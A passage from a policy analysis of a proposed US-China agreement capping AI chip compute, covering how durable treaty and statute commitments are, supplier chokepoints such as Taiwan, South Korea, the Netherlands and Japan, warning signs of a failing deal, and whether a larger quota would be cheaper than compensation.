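A treaty may not be much stronger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III* reports that presidents have ended dozens of treaties on their own since the 1970s. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that leaving an agreement should require as much participation by Congress as joining it did. Beijing would be unwise to rely on that argument, since presidents have acted otherwise for decades.

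An implementing statute offers more protection. Congress has usually approved free trade agreements by majority vote in each house (Congressional Research Service, 2016), and they need separate legislation to take effect. If a president withdraws from such an agreement, the legislation stays in force unless Congress has made it depend on the agreement. The tariff ceiling suggested earlier should therefore be in a statute that ends only if inspectors report a serious breach or Congress repeals it.

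This difference could decide whether the second package succeeds. At the earlier renewal rate of 95 percent every two months, an executive tariff cut has a 74 percent chance of surviving each year, so the smaller state would expect to receive 44 percent of a five-year promise instead of 86 percent. The package's expected value would fall from 61 to 51, and the state would refuse it.

### Who else can block delivery

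Companies have to deliver what governments promise. Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales to China and told investors to expect no revenue from there. American AI developers would probably serve China only if they were legally required or paid to do so.

Four other suppliers matter, though to different parts of the package:

- Taiwan manufactures the H200. It could refuse to make chips for China under a deal that it thought weakened its own security.
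- South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and each H200 needs six stacks. A million H200s would need 6 million stacks, which other buyers also want.
- The Netherlands and Japan control exports of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Neither package needs their consent to sell more machines, but both governments would have to cooperate if the deal limited Chinese chip factories.

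The Match Act, also in the defence bill, could reduce the choices available to the Netherlands and Japan. Eastland reports that it would have American officials negotiate with allies first and then apply controls directly to foreign companies, which would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. If the act becomes law, Washington can withhold equipment without Dutch or Japanese consent, but it still can't make either country supply the equipment.

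Trump's own position is also uncertain. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, without details. He also said he wanted to sell China only older chips, and would accept selling none. In the same appearance, he said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Taken literally, this would rule out new American-owned data centres in third countries, the most practical way to rent chips to China under supervision.

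### Signs that a package is failing

The simplest sign of failure is a late delivery. The second package promises a million H200s over five years, or 50,000 a quarter. If fewer than 45,000 arrived in each of two consecutive quarters, the reviewer could record a failure, unless Beijing had blocked the imports. Model access needs a similar check on hours of service and response times.

New conditions on a benefit are an early warning because they can reduce it without formally withdrawing it. In July 2026, during the trade truce, Washington imposed 12.5 percent tariffs on 60 trading partners, including China, over forced labour, according to Hindustan Times' *A timeline of Trump and Xi's journey from tariff war*. Khawam also mentions reports that Beijing required companies to buy domestic chips alongside American ones. Under a quota, that condition would keep Chinese factories making the chips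 that imports were supposed to replace. In that case, the reviewer should check that inspectors had seen an equal amount of capacity destroyed.

Signs of a rising baseline can include a state's request to correct its original declaration upwards, or its construction of data-centre halls and power lines far beyond what its quota can use. One correction could be fixing an honest mistake, but several that all raise the payment would justify an audit and a pause in payments based on the disputed figures.

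Better models are harder to interpret as evidence of cheating. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, says that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after a year the same chips can do the work of 2.8 times as many. A state might also double the share of its quota that it uses for its largest training run. Together, these changes would make its best model look as if it had used almost six times as much compute as last year's, even if the state had stayed within its quota.

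If the apparent increase were twentyfold, inspectors would have good reason to investigate. They could compare electricity use with declared chips, ask for the run's records and test the model for signs of distillation. They might still find that Chinese researchers had discovered a better method. The parties should decide in advance whether such a discovery counts as a breach, because a treaty that limits only chips wouldn't prohibit it.

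### Would a larger quota be cheaper?

Instead of assembling these benefits, the larger state could offer the smaller state a larger quota. If the 20 million cap were divided 12 to 8, the smaller state would give up nothing and need no compensation. The larger state would lose 3 million H100-equivalents, worth about 25 units at the net price, which is much less than the 52 units it would lose through costs and erosion under the second package.

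This objection is strong if Washington mainly fears losing control of AI and cares about the world's total compute, since both divisions allow 20 million. A split of 10 million each might even reduce the total, because the smaller state would otherwise have reached only 8 million. Equal limits may also be easier to negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander reject deals that trade chips for restraint and favour "parallel" steps that each government would take anyway. They oppose using the current AI dialogue to negotiate limits of any kind, but equal quotas are closer to their approach than unequal quotas with compensation.

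The objection fails if Washington mainly wants to keep its lead. A 12 to 8 division cuts the American advantage from 3:1 to 1.5:1, and the smaller state shows no restraint, so the gain of 100 disappears. Paying for an unequal quota makes sense only if keeping the 3:1 lead is worth more to Washington than the 52 it costs.

A somewhat larger quota could make up a shortfall in the package. If Congress refused to write the tariff cuts into law, the second package would fall about 9 units short. Each additional 100,000 H100-equivalents of quota is worth 2 units to the smaller state, so raising the quota by about 460,000 would restore the deal. The larger state would lose about 15 units, leaving it with 33.

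The first package already does something similar, because 500,000 chips outside a quota of 5 million amount to a quota of 5.5 million. Openly offering 5.5 million would be better, because the erosion would be the same but the smaller state could use its own chips and wouldn't depend on American licences.

The quota could also start at 5 million and rise by 500,000 a year. It would then average 6 million over five years, which would reduce the loss from 60 to 40 and make the smaller share easier to accept at home. But it would reach 6 million, the level the larger state feared, at the start of the third year. Washington might agree if it expected better safety methods by then, and it would probably want the power to delay an increase if they weren't ready. Beijing could rely more on the schedule if each increase happened automatically unless both governments agreed to postpone it.
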